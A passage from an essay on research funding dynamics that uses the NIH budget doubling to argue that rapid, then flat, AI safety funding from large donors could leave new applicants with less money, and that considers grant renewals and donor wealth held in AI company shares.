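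If applications also double, from 80 a year to 160, the success rate rises from 31% before the growth to 41% in the last year of growth. It then drops to 26%, even though the agency has twice as much money as it had at the start. If the budget grew more slowly, at 5% for five years, the number of new grants would fall by about 16% when growth stopped, instead of 36%.

The NIH's experience shows that a field can end up with more disappointed applicants after a large permanent funding increase than it had before. Roughly the same thing happened to the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants in 2023 after a temporary increase. This doesn't mean the NIH's extra money was wasted. The agency still supported far more research in 2006 than in 1998, and a low success rate doesn't measure how good that research was.

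AI safety could face the same problem on a larger scale because its funding is growing much faster. Suppose Coefficient Giving spends $1 billion on AI safety in 2026 and again in 2027. If everyone funded in 2025 gets the same amount in 2026, about $650 million is left for new projects and expansion. If organisations that received $700 million in 2026 then need the same amount in 2027, only $300 million is left, less than half as much as the year before, even though the total budget is unchanged.

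A foundation can protect its grantees for a few years by setting aside the full cost of a long grant at the start, but eventually they will need renewals. Failing to renew grants could also do harm that was less of a concern in medicine, because AI safety researchers who run out of funding can often find work at an AI company, and some of those jobs would be in capabilities. The risk of losing funding is greater if the new donors' wealth consists of shares in one or two AI companies, since a fall in the share price would affect many grantees at once. Donors can reduce this risk by selling enough shares to cover their grants before promising them.
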